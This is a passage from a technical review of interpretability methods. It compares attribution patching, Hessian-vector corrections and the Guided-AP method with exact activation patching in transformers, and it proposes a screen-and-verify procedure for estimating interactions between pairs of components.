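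- *It is local.* The bound is proportional to $p_j$, so it is close to zero for a position that receives almost no attention, even if a large patch would move attention there.
- *It has no sign.* Khemais argues that no simple rule based on the two single effects should predict the sign of the interaction.

The measured interactions neither follow the bound nor contradict it. Khemais searched for IOI circuits of up to six components in the same model, using five pairs of names. Three of the circuits contained both a head and an MLP layer, and in each, Khemais zeroed one head and one MLP layer, separately and together. The interactions were 6.6%, 12.4% and 32.7% of the combined size of the two single effects. The sign of the interaction matched a rule based on the sum of the single effects in two of the three circuits, but three cases are too few to test the rule.

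In a larger set of measurements, Khemais trained five small transformers on a synthetic task and compared the true effect of ablating components in several layers with a prediction that holds every other component's contribution fixed. Khemais split the prediction's error into a part that arises when one layer is edited at a time and a part that appears only when several layers are edited together. The median size was 0.31 logits for the first part and 0.59 for the second, but only 0.30 for the total error, because the two parts often cancelled. A method that accounted for only one part could therefore be less accurate than one that ignored both.

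### How a direct test would work

None of these three studies computed a cross term for the pairs it ablated. Zhang and Wang compared their second-order correction with exact patches of single components, and the benchmark they used for circuits scores a whole circuit at once, so neither test checks the estimate for an individual pair. Gong and colleagues came closest to testing a pairwise estimate. Their difference of two attribution-patching scores ranked backup heads almost as well as exact ablation did, but a ranking test doesn't show whether the estimated interactions have the right size.

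Using the IOI measurements would fill the gap with little compute. All 44 pairs include one of the four S-inhibition heads, and one HVP gives a head's cross terms with every other head, so four HVPs per prompt would cover all the pairs. Half-exact scores would take 14 gradients per prompt, one for the original run and one for each run with a single S-inhibition head or earlier head patched.

The estimates would have to model overwriting the heads' outputs, because the exact runs overwrote them. An ordinary Hessian-vector product (HVP) assumes that changes are added to the outputs instead. Even a perfect estimate of that kind would miss the part of the 36 positive interactions that arises because one head passes on another head's effect.

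Testing all pairs of heads in GPT-2 small is also feasible. At the speed that Zhang and colleagues measured on Qwen3-8B, a much larger model, exact patching would take about a minute and a half per prompt, or two and a half hours for 100 prompts. It would be worth reporting results separately for the strongest interactions, because most pairs of heads probably interact very little and an estimator that always returned zero could therefore have a low average error.

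### Guided-AP: exact patches for single effects

Zhang and colleagues tested derivatives against exact patches with attention to the compute each takes, but again only for single effects. Their method, *Guided-AP*, uses a few exact patches to correct the attribution-patching scores of components that it never patches. On a single prompt, it works as follows:

1. Run attribution patching on all the neurons in a layer.
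2. Sort the neurons by the size of their scores, divide them into eight equal groups, and draw eight neurons at random from each group.
3. Patch these 64 neurons exactly and take the median error of their scores.
4. Add the median error to the score of every neuron that hasn't been patched.
5. Patch the 192 neurons with the largest remaining scores and use their exact effects.

The method works because errors within a prompt often have the same sign. In about half the cases, at least three quarters of the neurons in a layer had errors of the same sign.

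On Gemma-2-9B, Guided-AP had a lower mean absolute error than a baseline that used the same running time for exact patches of the top-scoring neurons. The reduction was 17.4% on IOI, 19.9% on subject-verb agreement and 26.2% on factual completion. It was 11% to 24% on Qwen3-14B and 14% to 18% on Qwen3-32B.

The table compares it with other methods on 30 prompts per task. The error is the sum of absolute errors over a layer's 14,336 neurons, divided by the sum of the absolute exact effects. Time is in seconds per layer. The HVP methods corrected the 256 neurons with the largest scores.

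| Method | IOI error | IOI time | Factual error | Factual time | Agreement error | Agreement time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 1.474% | 0.29 | 1.828% | 0.28 | 1.404% | 0.29 |
| Exact patches of top neurons | 1.292% | 2.61 | 1.725% | 1.29 | 0.909% | 1.67 |
| One-step HVP | 1.321% | 18.69 | 1.758% | 18.70 | 1.029% | 18.76 |
| Five-step HVP | 1.313% | 169.23 | 1.757% | 169.15 | 0.928% | 169.68 |
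| Guided-AP | 0.952% | 2.69 | 1.230% | 1.30 | 0.723% | 1.64 |
| Exact patches of all neurons | 0% | 125.24 | 0% | 53.43 | 0% | 69.23 |

The HVP comparison doesn't give the methods equal running time. The five-step correction took 63 to 130 times as long as Guided-AP and was still less accurate. Correcting 256 neurons this way took longer than patching all 14,336 exactly. In the time Guided-AP took on IOI, one-step HVPs could have corrected only about 33 neurons.

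The result provides little information about how accurate the HVP correction was on the neurons that received it. One step, five steps, and Integrated Gradients with four or eight points all gave nearly the same error on IOI, probably because almost all of the remaining error came from the other 14,080 neurons, whose scores these methods did not change.

The choice of neurons for the pilot also mattered, because the errors of the top-scoring neurons were a poor guide to the errors of the others. Zhang and colleagues took the median error from the top-scoring neurons, which a researcher would patch anyway, and added it to the estimates for the rest. This raised the error in eight of nine settings and nearly doubled it on two of the three Gemma tasks.

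Guided-AP estimates the effect of patching one component at a time, and Zhang and colleagues caution that accurate single effects don't guarantee that a jointly patched circuit behaves as expected. A common correction is also unlikely to work for pairs. The local cross term was too large by a factor of two in the cubic example and far too small for a matching query and key, so the errors may not go in a consistent direction across pairs. If most pairs barely interact, the median error will also be close to zero, and the correction would change little. Guided-AP's use of a representative sample does carry over to pairs.

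### Screening pairs and verifying them

A search for interactions can combine an inexpensive estimate for every pair with exact patches for a few. One way to do it is this:

1. *Fix the experiment.* Choose the metric, the contrasting prompts, and either overwriting or adding. Every later step has to use the same choices.
2. *Screen.* Compute the half-exact score of every pair, which also gives all the exact single effects. Cross terms are an alternative, but they take more compute and leave both patches at first order.
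3. *Rank.* Every pair has two half-exact scores, one for each choice of which component to patch. Rank the pair by the larger of the two in absolute value, because for a primary component and its backup one of them can be zero.
4. *Verify.* Patch the highest-ranked pairs together, on prompts that the screen didn't use, and calculate the exact interaction from the four runs. Fresh prompts matter because the top of any noisy ranking contains pairs that scored high by chance.
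5. *Sample.* Draw a random sample from the pairs that weren't verified and patch those exactly too.

Verifying pairs with exact patching removes false positives, because it replaces an estimate with a measurement. If a pair's cross term is 12 but its exact interaction is 0.01, one joint run shows the error, and the pair is dropped from the results.

Verification by exact patching can't correct the estimates for pairs that the screen missed, because the researcher never patches them. For the smooth maximum with $\beta = 100$, the cross term is −0.004 and the exact interaction is −0.89. A ranking by cross terms would place this pair among thousands that don't interact. Verifying twice as many pairs lowers the cut-off, but the researcher would have to verify almost every pair to reach one with a score near zero. A list in which every reported pair is correct can therefore still omit most of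 the strong interactions.

The random sample measures how often this happens. Suppose a researcher screens the 10,296 pairs of heads in GPT-2 small, verifies the top 200, and finds that 60 have an interaction larger than 0.1 in absolute value. In a random sample of 300 of the remaining 10,096 pairs, 3 also exceed this threshold. If 1% of the remaining pairs exceed it, the screen missed about 101 pairs. It would then have found 60 of about 161 interactions above the threshold, or 37%.

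The estimate is uncertain because it rests on only three pairs. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 21 to 292 missed pairs, so the screen may have found anywhere from 17% to 74% of the strong interactions. If none of 300 sampled pairs were strong, the screen could still have missed about 100 at the 95% confidence level. If it missed only 10, the researcher would have to sample about 2,600 pairs, a quarter of the total, to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of them.

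A sample of a given size is more informative if it includes more of the pairs that are more likely to have an interaction the second-order estimate missed, such as those whose heads have saturated attention. The researcher then has to weight each sampled pair by the number of pairs it represents. Every unverified pair also needs some chance of selection, or the result will leave out part of the population.

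The number of prompts also affects the miss rate. For the S-inhibition pair with the widest interval, averaging over 50 prompts instead of 1,000 would give an uncertainty of about ±0.14. With a threshold of 0.1, some pairs would then count as misses because of noise. About 400 prompts would reduce the uncertainty to ±0.05. Testing 500 pairs on 400 prompts takes 200,000 joint runs, or about half an hour at the speed measured on Qwen3-8B.

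Finally, the researcher can patch all the components of interest at once, which takes one more run per prompt. The difference between this joint effect and the sum of the single effects and verified interactions is the total of what the sum leaves out, including missed pairs and interactions among three or more components. A large difference proves that something is missing, but a small one is weaker evidence that nothing is, because large interactions of opposite sign can cancel, as they did among the 26 heads of the IOI circuit.
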